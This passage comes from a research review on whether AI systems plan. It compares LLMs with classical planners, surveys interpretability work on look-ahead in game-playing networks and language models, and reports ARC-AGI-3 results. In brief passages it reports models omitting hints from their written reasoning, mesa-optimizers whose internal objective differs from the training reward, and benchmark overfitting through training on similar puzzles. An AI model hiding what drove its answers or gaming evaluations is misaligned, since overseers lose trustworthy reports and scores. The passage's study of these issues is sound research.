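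Three classical planners, LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, were run on the same tasks with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu had won parts of the 2023 competition.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
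| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

This is a large improvement from 2023, when GPT-4 failed most tasks with five blocks or fewer. But Gemini's lead over the best planner is small, and each model had only one attempt, so a repeat might change the order. The three planners combined would have solved at least 253 tasks, because different planners were best in different domains.

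The effect of renaming has shrunk as well. DeepSeek-R1 lost 41% of its solved tasks, GPT-5 26% and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6%.

The next table shows how the results varied between domains. Judging by its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised only the first four despite the random strings.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Best planner | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
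| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile (robots paint a floor) | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 31 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 34 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 38 | 45 | 45 | 44 |

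Gemini's total fell by seven tasks both in the four domains it recognised, from 104 to 97, and in the other four, from 141 to 134. If its score on obfuscated tasks depended on recalling knowledge of particular domains, it should have lost many more tasks in the domains it didn't recognise.

The equal losses are partly a coincidence. In the first group, Gemini lost eleven tasks across three domains and gained four in Transport. Renaming can't make a task easier in principle, so the gain suggests that differences of a few tasks can arise by chance. The comparison also depends on the reasoning Google shows users, and Gemini may have recognised a domain without this appearing in the text.

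Even if the model never recognised those four domains, it may not have searched. It could have applied a general method, such as delivering things one at a time, that fit the domain's structure. That method is enough for Miconic, because a lift can always carry its passengers one by one.

### Where models and planners differ

The language models were strongest in domains with repetitive plans. In Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way path to a gate, where he has to tighten nuts. Each spanner works only once, so he must collect enough on the way, and the obvious rule is to pick up every one. Planners that ignore delete lists can miss this because their estimates count a used spanner as still usable, so picking up a second one doesn't improve the estimate. LAMA, which relies partly on such an estimate, solved only 15 of the 45 tasks, while Gemini and GPT-5 solved all of them.

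Childsnack has a similar trap. Some children can't eat gluten, so a planner gets stuck if it uses up the gluten-free bread on the others. Making the gluten-free sandwiches first avoids this. Corrêa and colleagues took their domains from a part of the competition meant for planners that learn from example tasks. Such domains may favour systems that can find a simple rule.

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes to marked squares but can't pull them back, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A rule that covers every layout is harder to find, and the classical planners stayed ahead of the models by 22 to 15. The planners also stayed well ahead in Rovers and Miconic, where searching is less obviously the difficulty. Plans in these two domains can run to more than a thousand actions, and the models may simply have made mistakes along the way, although GPT-5 wrote one valid Miconic plan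 with 1,729 actions.

Gemini often solved Blocksworld problems by taking every stack apart and then building the required ones. This explains how it could handle hundreds of blocks without considering many alternatives, and why its success there is little evidence of how well it can search.

The models also use far more computing power. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners for the same tasks.

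### Shortest plans and unreachable goals

The comparison accepted any valid plan. Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be as short as possible, although they didn't test this.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind seem to disagree in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026). They tested Gemini 3 Pro on large Blocksworld tasks and report in their abstract that models track the shortest possible plan length "with near-perfect precision". Their detailed results are much weaker. On the standard tasks with many goal blocks, the model solved about 58% and found a shortest plan for only 21%.

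The classical planner that Bohnet and colleagues used for comparison, which guarantees shortest plans, solved none of the tasks. But it had only 60 seconds for each, and the tasks had an easy structure that it wasn't built to exploit. Each block needed for the goal tower stood in a different tower, so a shortest plan was to clear the blocks above each one and then build the goal tower. A short program that followed this rule would solve all the tasks almost instantly. When they put two of the needed blocks in each tower, Gemini solved about as many tasks as before but found a shortest plan for only 10%. Its valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary.

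When Gemini succeeded, it wrote about 47 reasoning tokens for every action in the shortest plan, regardless of task size. A search that runs into dead ends should need extra work on some tasks, so this steady rate suggests that Gemini was following a procedure. It could still follow one when the researchers described the same tasks as changes to an abstract graph, without mentioning blocks or towers, though it began to fail earlier.

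To guarantee a shortest plan, a system has to rule out all shorter ones, and to recognise an impossible task it has to rule out every plan. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found a related weakness in smaller models with up to 27 billion parameters. They analysed which of eight kinds of questions about planning tasks the models tended to get right together. The results pointed to two separate abilities: judging which actions are possible and what they change, and judging which facts can ever become true and which must become true on the way to the goal.

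Larger models and those that wrote out their reasoning were better at predicting the effects of single actions but hardly better at search. Huang and colleagues also gave the models files in which to list the states still to explore, the states already visited and the dead ends, as a search program would. For seven of the eight models that could use the files properly, overall accuracy was no better than with ordinary written reasoning. The study shows that a model can predict the effects of single actions and still be poor at search. Frontier models may not share this weakness, since the models in the study are much weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

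### Does the written reasoning show the real method?

The reasoning that models write often looks like search. Shojaee and colleagues extracted every complete solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered while working on a puzzle. On medium-difficulty puzzles, it usually wrote several wrong solutions before a correct one. On easy puzzles, it often found the answer early and then continued with wrong alternatives, whereas a search program that needed only one solution would have stopped.

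Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether such text has to describe the method that produces the answer. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), they trained small transformers to find paths through mazes. The training examples listed the squares that an A* search reached and explored, followed by the path it found. Because A* follows exact rules, a program could check each step the transformers wrote.

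The networks often found a correct path after writing a record that broke the rules of A*. Stechly and colleagues then trained other networks on mazes paired with records from different mazes. These networks did about as well as the first group, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Both groups did much better than networks trained on the paths alone, so the extra text helped for some reason other than describing a correct search of the maze.

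These networks were small and learned only one task, so large reasoning models may depend more on what their text says. If a task needs more sequential steps than one forward pass allows, the written tokens have to carry the intermediate results, but possibly in a form that doesn't match what a human reader takes the words to mean.

A 2025 Anthropic study also found direct evidence that large models leave things out of their written reasoning. The researchers slipped hints about the answers into multiple-choice questions and picked out the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

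Bohnet and colleagues note that Google's public interface returns a summary of Gemini's reasoning instead of the full text. This weakens the evidence about which domains Gemini recognised and how it solved Blocksworld. The plans themselves still give some support to the account of Blocksworld, because a plan that takes every stack apart is easy to recognise.

### Models that write search programs

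A language model can also contribute to planning without producing the plan. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp gave a model a description of a domain and asked it to write several heuristics in Python. They tested them in a simple search program on practice tasks, then used the best one for all the new tasks in that domain.

For Blocksworld, such a heuristic might count two actions for every block that is in the wrong place or rests on one that is. In Sussman's anomaly, where C starts on top of A, this applies to all three blocks, so the estimate is six, which is the minimum number of actions needed. The heuristic doesn't distinguish between lifting C first and picking up B first, because both reduce the estimate to five, so the search tries them to find out which is right.

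The best heuristics solved many more new tasks than the standard ones that planners compute from a task description, even though the search program was written in slow Python and the competing programs in optimised C++. Alexander Tuisov, Yonatan Vernik and Alexander Shleyfman reported similar results for some domains in *LLM-Generated Heuristics for AI Planning* (2025). They described the tasks in ordinary code, which let them include problems that are hard to express in PDDL.

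This division of labour resembles that of the 2002 planning competition, where people wrote the advice for planners such as TLPlan. A language model can now write comparable advice from what it has learned about programming and similar problems. The search program applies only legal actions and checks the goal itself, so a bad heuristic can waste time but can't make it return an invalid plan. This approach also saves compute, because the language model needs to run only once per domain instead of once per task.

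The combined system can pursue any goal that the description language can express, even if the model that wrote the heuristic can't search. If the rules change, for example by limiting the space on the table in Blocksworld, the search program needs only an updated description. But the old heuristic ignores the limit and may guide the search badly, so the model may have to write a new one.

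## 2024–2026: looking for planning inside trained networks

A network's plans and written reasoning don't reliably show how it works, so some researchers have studied its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They have found learned look-ahead in networks that play Sokoban and chess, and a more limited kind in language models.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple formula that extracts one piece of information from a network's activations. To find out whether a network has chosen a route for a box before it starts pushing, researchers can run the network on thousands of puzzles and record its activations and later moves. They then fit the formula to predict the moves from the activations, and test it on new puzzles.

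A probe's good score can mislead because the activations may contain a copy of the board, from which a powerful probe might work out the solution itself. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe simple and comparing it with one fitted to the raw board or to an untrained network. Even if the solution is there in the activations, the network may not use it, in which case changing that information would not change what the network does.

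In an intervention, researchers change the activations and watch what the network does. If they replace activations that a probe decodes as "left" with ones it decodes as "up", and the network then pushes the box up, those activations help determine the move, which a probe alone can't show. Interventions also need a comparison, because almost any large disturbance will change a network's behaviour somehow.

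### A Sokoban network that plays better if it waits

In *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network to play the box-pushing game Sokoban by trial and error. They gave it rewards but no search procedure or model of the rules. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries activations over from one move to the next. It has three main layers and runs through them three times before each move.

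After training, the network solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. Three networks whose structure imitated a planning method solved between 56% and 84%. But an ordinary network without recurrence solved 96%, so a high score is not good evidence of planning.

In a more revealing test, Guez and colleagues made the trained network wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level, while the board stayed the same and its moves had no effect. The wait gave it no new information, but improved its results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. After training on levels with four boxes, the network also lost only 3.5% in performance on levels with seven. The researchers concluded that it had learned an approximate planning algorithm "tailored to the domain". They based this on behaviour alone, though, and a complicated set of rules might behave the same way.

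### Reading and changing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside a network of the same design. They fitted probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the next box on it will leave. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never.

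In each layer, the network holds 32 numbers for every square, and the probe uses only one square's numbers at a time. For each possible answer, it multiplies them by a separate set of 32 weights and adds up the results, then picks the answer with the highest total. These probes did far better than probes given the raw board.

Together, the answers form a map of arrows that usually lead from each box to a target. Bush and colleagues watched the map change during the first few steps of a level. Chains of arrows grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. In one level, the network first formed an obvious route that didn't work, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target a box should go to. When the researchers made the network wait five steps, its arrows predicted its later moves more and more accurately.

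The researchers then changed the arrows. To make the network treat a square as having answer *k*, they added the probe's own weights for that answer:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

Here *g* is the list of 32 numbers for the square, and *w*<sub>k</sub> is the list of weights. They built levels in which either the player or a box had a short route and a long one. They marked the short route with "never", added one arrow at the start of the long route, and made no other changes. An intervention counted as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route.

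| Layer changed | Player's route | Player's route, random change | Box's route | Box's route, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes worked fairly often in most cases, so some of the effect comes from merely disturbing the network, though almost none of it does for boxes in the third layer. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the network also produced new arrows along the rest of the long route, so it had formed a different plan and wasn't just following the one altered arrow.

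The researchers had made these simple levels by hand. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) used difficult levels from a standard collection. Their probe predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with at least 90% accuracy. Changing the activations it read sent the box in the intended direction in 49.3% of cases. In 82.5% of cases, at least one of the three alternative directions worked.

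Their other probes show why interventions matter. One predicted which box the network would push next, scoring 74 out of 100, but changing that information had the intended effect only 5.5% of the time.

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the network sometimes walked in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. They suspected that circling gave it time to improve its plan. Its plans were worse than usual when a circle began, and improved about 60% faster during circles than at other times. When they made the network wait six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The network had apparently learned when it needed more computation.

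### How the network builds a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. The network stores its activations in 96 channels, each of which is a grid with one number per square. They found that 59 of these represent paths. A high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. The network builds a path roughly as follows:

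1. It activates a few squares next to the boxes and the targets.
2. With each run through its layers, it extends these beginnings by a few squares, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. It prefers to continue straight and turns when it has to.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers where a path would fail. The connections that extend paths also carry these numbers back along the path and erase its last few steps, which leaves room for another route.
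4. If two directions compete on the same square, each weakens the other until only the stronger is left.

In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down. Both routes were active in the network at first, but one suppressed the other within two moves. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

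The researchers also erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels reduced the share by only 10.5%, while erasing that of 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

The 2024 paper suggested, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search, meaning that it doesn't generate several plans, evaluate their outcomes and choose the best. The researchers found no sign that the network assigns a value to each plan, and the amount of waiting a level required was unrelated to how many states an A* search explored. The 2025 paper instead claims that the network is a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that does its own searching.

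The later evidence is stronger because it shows competing routes and a mechanism that chooses between them. But the network mostly compares directions on a single square rather than complete plans, so it only loosely fits the earlier definition of search. I put more weight on the mechanism than on either label.

The network's internal scores also differ from its training reward. The reward penalised every step, but the scores don't depend on a path's length. The network usually prefers short routes only because they connect sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. This is a harmless example of the mismatch that Hubinger and colleagues worried about.

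The planner is retargetable in the narrow sense that it plans towards whatever squares the board marks as targets. Although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, it solved a 40-by-40 level after researchers made its path-extending connections 1.4 times as strong. However, those connections encode how boxes move in Sokoban, and the network has no input for a new rule, such as allowing the player to pull boxes, or for a different kind of goal, such as gathering the boxes in a corner. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network of this design that played a version of Pac-Man, but that network had to learn its game separately.

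### A later move in Leela's calculations

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero's network without its tree search. The network, a transformer rated above 2600 on Lichess, keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

In one example from Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, where Black has to take it with a pawn. White's rook then goes to h4 and delivers checkmate. The sacrifice makes sense only because of the rook move, so a network that looks ahead should have information about that move when it chooses the knight move. The researchers looked for that information on h4, the rook's destination.

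The researchers used activation patching. They slightly altered a board, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that Leela rated the winning move lower. They ran the network on both boards, then copied the activations for one square in one layer from the altered board into the run on the original. If this made Leela much less likely to choose the winning move, the replaced activations held information needed to choose it. The researchers picked alterations that affected Leela strongly but hardly affected a weaker network, to avoid just testing for obvious features of the position.

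In the tenth layer, patching the square where the player's next move would land had an average effect equivalent to reducing the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. The changed square and the first move's destination also mattered, as expected. Patching the most important of the other 61 squares had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

The researchers also found that one attention head in the network's twelfth layer often carries information from the later move's square to the first move's square. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in its input. In more than 10% of puzzles, cutting the link between those two squares, one of 4,096 in the head, reduced the right move's probability by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%. Cutting all the other links in the head had much less effect.

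A probe on Leela predicted the player's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy. The patching and cutting experiments give good reason to think that Leela uses this information.

Jenner and colleagues selected positions likely to require look-ahead. They kept about 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles, the ones that Leela could solve and a weaker version couldn't. The study therefore doesn't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games. It also followed only one line of play and didn't test whether Leela compares several.

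Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined how far ahead Leela looks and whether it compares alternatives. Cruz found signs of information about the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves, although the probe was much less accurate for the seventh. In 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good lines, disrupting a later move in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other. This would be expected if Leela compares the two lines, but the effects were fairly small.

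Different attention heads also matter in different types of position. The one Jenner and colleagues found is most important when the opponent captures on the square the first piece moved to, and it responds especially strongly before checkmate. It helps with the third, fifth and seventh moves, so it isn't limited to a fixed number of moves ahead. Cruz concedes that the results can't show whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching, and suggests testing the network on chess with slightly altered rules. Without such a test, the evidence supports learned look-ahead in ordinary chess, but not a planner that could pursue another goal.

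### Right moves that the network finds and discards

Look-ahead inside a network doesn't always determine what the network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which move Leela would have played if its computation had ended at each layer in turn. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which the move from an earlier layer was right but the final move was wrong.

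Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles. The later move's square still had an unusually large effect, and a probe could predict the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles Leela solved. So Leela was still looking ahead, but something else outweighed the look-ahead. In 87.3% of these puzzles the winning line included a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela played a quiet move instead.

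Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play, which helps Leela in most games. They adjusted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

This is good evidence that cautious habits affect the result, but it may overstate how often they hide a solution the network has already found. In a more general collection of puzzles, the same adjustment also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Many puzzles have aggressive solutions, so a more aggressive network will solve more of them regardless of what it has worked out internally.

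The training target doesn't explain the mistakes either. When the researchers ran the tree search that Leela's network learns to imitate, the search gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average. A network can thus learn both look-ahead and habits from search, and the habits sometimes override the look-ahead.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the model's activations down into features, which are patterns that each correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how the features influenced one another.

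In one experiment, researchers gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended with "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began that second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line leading up to "green", although that doesn't rhyme. When they inserted words in 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word about 70% of the time.

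This resembles, on a very small scale, Wentworth's idea of replacing a planner's goal. When given an unexpected target word, the model arranges the earlier words to fit it. But the goal is always a word a few tokens ahead, so the experiment shows look-ahead in writing without showing a planner that could also handle other tasks, such as stacking blocks. Lindsey and colleagues also cautioned that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

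Later studies looked for the same behaviour in other models and found less of it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a clear mechanism for rhyming in larger models, which start the second line with little planning. About halfway through that line, features that signal its approaching end become active. These direct the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where it picks up the information it needs to rhyme. This mechanism helps the model rhyme without planning the whole line around a word.

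*What's the plan?* (2026) reports some planning even in the smallest models it covers. It measures how early and how strongly an upcoming rhyme influences the words before it. The effect increased with model size and with instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests. The paper also reports signs of planning in question answering.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) fitted probes to open-weight Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. A probe at the line break predicted the rhyme better than one at the first word of the new line, and this advantage grew with model size. The paper calls this information "planning-compatible", which is apt because a probe can't show that the model uses it to plan.

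These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different things: representing the sound that a rhyme needs, choosing a word, and adjusting the rest of the line to suit that word. A model can do each of these without doing the next. Only the last resembles working back from a goal, and it is also the hardest to demonstrate.

In 2024 Tianyi Men and colleagues found that when language models solved block-stacking tasks in Blocksworld, their middle and upper layers encoded the next few moves to some extent. This short lookahead fits language models' poor scores on longer tasks at the time.

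### Collections of narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found that language models do simple sums with what its subtitle calls a "bag of heuristics", rather than a general method. Individual neurons, the small units that make up a network's layers, respond to simple numerical patterns and make certain answers more likely. For example, one neuron responds when the answer is between 4 and 6, and raises the probability that the model writes 5.

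Many crude rules of this kind can combine to give an exact answer. Suppose a model has to add 47 and 36. One group of neurons might favour answers between 80 and 89, and another might favour numbers that end in 3. Neither group computes the sum, but 83 is the only number that both favour.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar split in how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. When it added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the sum while another determined its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one.

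These arithmetic results show that a network can do well on a task with an obvious general algorithm without learning that algorithm. This weakens the argument that training favours compact general methods, at least for tasks where many small rules are enough. Because arithmetic isn't planning, the results don't show that models plan with a bag of heuristics.

A 2024 study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues tests something closer to planning. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models nearly always gave valid routes, but the street map implied by their answers included many streets that don't exist. When the researchers forced a model to take occasional detours, it often failed to find a valid way to its destination, a problem hidden by its very good performance on ordinary trips. A model trained on random journeys handled detours much better than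 one trained on the shortest routes, which is consistent with the argument for learned planners that varied experience helps.

### Frontier models

None of these studies examines planning inside a frontier model of 2026. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a small, fast model even when Anthropic released it in 2024. Developers keep the weights of their strongest models secret, so outsiders can't fit probes to those models or alter their activations. The developers can, but they may not publish what they find.

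Planning is also harder to trace in reasoning models. Leela chooses a move in one forward pass, and Haiku's rhyme affects only a few words. A reasoning model may generate tens of thousands of tokens as it works and write down some of the alternatives it considers, so researchers would have to follow a plan from the activations into the text and back again.

Researchers could test whether such a model contains a general planner by looking for a mechanism that represents the goal in Blocksworld and checking whether the model also uses it to plan deliveries. They could then replace the goal inside that mechanism without changing the prompt, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the rhyme word. If the model pursued the new goal competently in both domains, that would be strong evidence for a shared planner. Separate mechanisms for blocks and deliveries would suggest a collection of specialised methods.

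## 2026: tasks where the rules and the goal must be discovered

A formal planning task gives the system its rules and its goal, even when researchers obfuscate the names. If a task withholds both, the system must try actions, infer their effects from the results, guess what counts as success, and then find a plan. Stored methods are harder to use in such a task because the system can't tell which of them fits until it has learned how the task works.

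### Why novelty is hard to guarantee

Withholding the rules makes a test harder only if the system hasn't already learned them. Designers can keep their puzzles off the internet, but a system may still have been trained on thousands of similar ones.

The ARC-AGI benchmarks, which François Chollet began in 2019 and the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation now runs, have had this problem. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Every puzzle has its own rule, and official scores come from private puzzles. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how training can weaken this protection. A model invents puzzles in the same style and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, the private ones may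 contain little that is new to the model.

The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not. Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the grids as digits, with no mention of ARC-AGI or of which colour each digit stood for. The model still called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, as the benchmark does. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, but it doesn't show how much that helped with the private puzzles.

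### What a player of ARC-AGI-3 sees

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press some of five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. A language model receives the grid as text, along with a short prompt saying that it is playing a game and its goal is to win.

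The player gets no other instructions. For example, a player might press a key and see a small square move, find that it stops at grey cells, and notice that a shape elsewhere rotates whenever the square crosses a certain spot. The player must then guess that the level ends when this shape matches another one. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

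The designers used no words, numbers or familiar symbols in the games, and tried to make them unlike existing games. They also checked that the games differed from one another. If a single program could solve two games and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions, the games were probably too similar.

The 25 public games serve only as a demonstration. Another 55 are semi-private and are used to test models that run on their developers' own servers, which creates a small risk of leaks. A further 55 are fully private and reserved for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so practice on the public games should help less than it did with the earlier benchmarks.

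These precautions can't stop a developer from training a model on many invented games in the same format. The foundation calls this "domain-specific overfitting" and tries to discount scores that result from it, but outsiders can't inspect a company's training data.

### Scoring against people

The foundation paid members of the public to play candidate games without instructions. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people have beaten each game. Most people would not beat them all. OpenAI estimates from the published records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

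The score depends on how many actions a player needs, including those spent finding out the rules. For each level, the human baseline *h* is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. With an even number of finishers, it is the higher of the two middle values. A system that takes *a* actions scores

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

on that level, so taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus that can make up for slower levels, but no game can score above 100%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last contributes a third. The foundation stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

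Counting actions matters because a program can finish many levels with little understanding of them. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that, without any training, maps the states it has reached and systematically tries actions from them. On six games from an early preview, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels, far more than the language models of the time. Such a search can succeed by trying enough actions, but it scores badly if it needs many more than a person does.

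### From 0.50% to 99.9% in six months

The best model at the March release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% after an April revision of the figures. A system would score about the same if it finished, at human speed, only the first level of one in every thirteen five-level games. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back) and 99.9% with another.

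OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had criticised the official harness in July for discarding the model's private reasoning after every move. The harness kept the model's past moves and the brief notes written with them, but deleted the oldest of these once the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises older material. With these changes, the score of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

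OpenAI had an interest in that result, but the foundation also found a large effect when it tested Astra both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the semi-private games. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from move to move and uses compaction. Developers can set how much a model reasons, and the table shows the results for each setting.

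| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI systems could finish the games. But the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished.

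### Where the planning happens

Unlike AlphaZero's search program, neither harness looks ahead or suggests moves, so Astra has to do the planning itself. The Provider Adapter's advantage comes from what it lets Astra remember. Astra needs to retain what it has learned, such as what a switch does, and any plan it is partway through, so that it doesn't have to work them out again. With the Standard harness, it has to write all of this in its notes. Astra's planning therefore extends over many moves and depends on a record of earlier work, unlike the look-ahead that researchers found within one forward pass of a chess network.

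The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the Provider Adapter with effort set to "none" beat the Standard harness with maximum effort by 34 points. Memory seems to matter more than long reasoning before each move. But Astra may still have reasoned at "none", because it could work things out in its visible replies. If it did more of its thinking there, more of that thinking carried over to the next move, which might also explain why "none" scored twice as high as "low" with the Standard harness.

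Astra's notes contain recognisable plans. Astra invented a shorthand for each game, and in one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to two coloured mechanisms. The earlier experiments with maze networks showed that written steps may not reflect how a network finds its answer. Astra's notes are better evidence because, with the Standard harness, its earlier thinking influences later moves mainly through them.

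In another test, the foundation let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. It also wrote search algorithms and models of the games' rules. Astra therefore produced both the planner and the problem description that people usually supply to classical planners. The foundation warns that these results reflect the model and its tools together, and its human testers had no such tools.

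No stored plan would fit a private level, since each has its own rules and layout. The same model also had to work out and pursue a different goal in each game. But it could have stored methods for doing this. Trying each key once, watching what changes and testing predictions are useful in almost any game of this kind, and standard search programs are easy to find in textbooks. In March the foundation argued that AI models' reasoning ability was tied to their knowledge of a domain, while people's was not. We can't tell from Astra's score whether it knows more about how such games tend to work or depends less on such knowledge.

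Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggesting that people may come to see Astra as the first artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The foundation does not claim this. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not prove AGI. Unlike many problems outside the benchmark, its games have levels with a definite end, and the same action in the same state always has the same result. Live Science also reports complaints that Astra's scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation. The foundation's description of the Provider Adapter gives this little support, because the harness changes what the model remembers but gives it no advice about the games.

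### Time horizons for software work

The median human attempt at an ARC game took 7.4 minutes. Longer tasks give a system more chances to make a mistake and more reasons to change its plan. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how well they handle longer tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% time horizon as the length of task at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert takes, and the agent is usually several times faster.

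METR gives each agent more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs it six times on each. It then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

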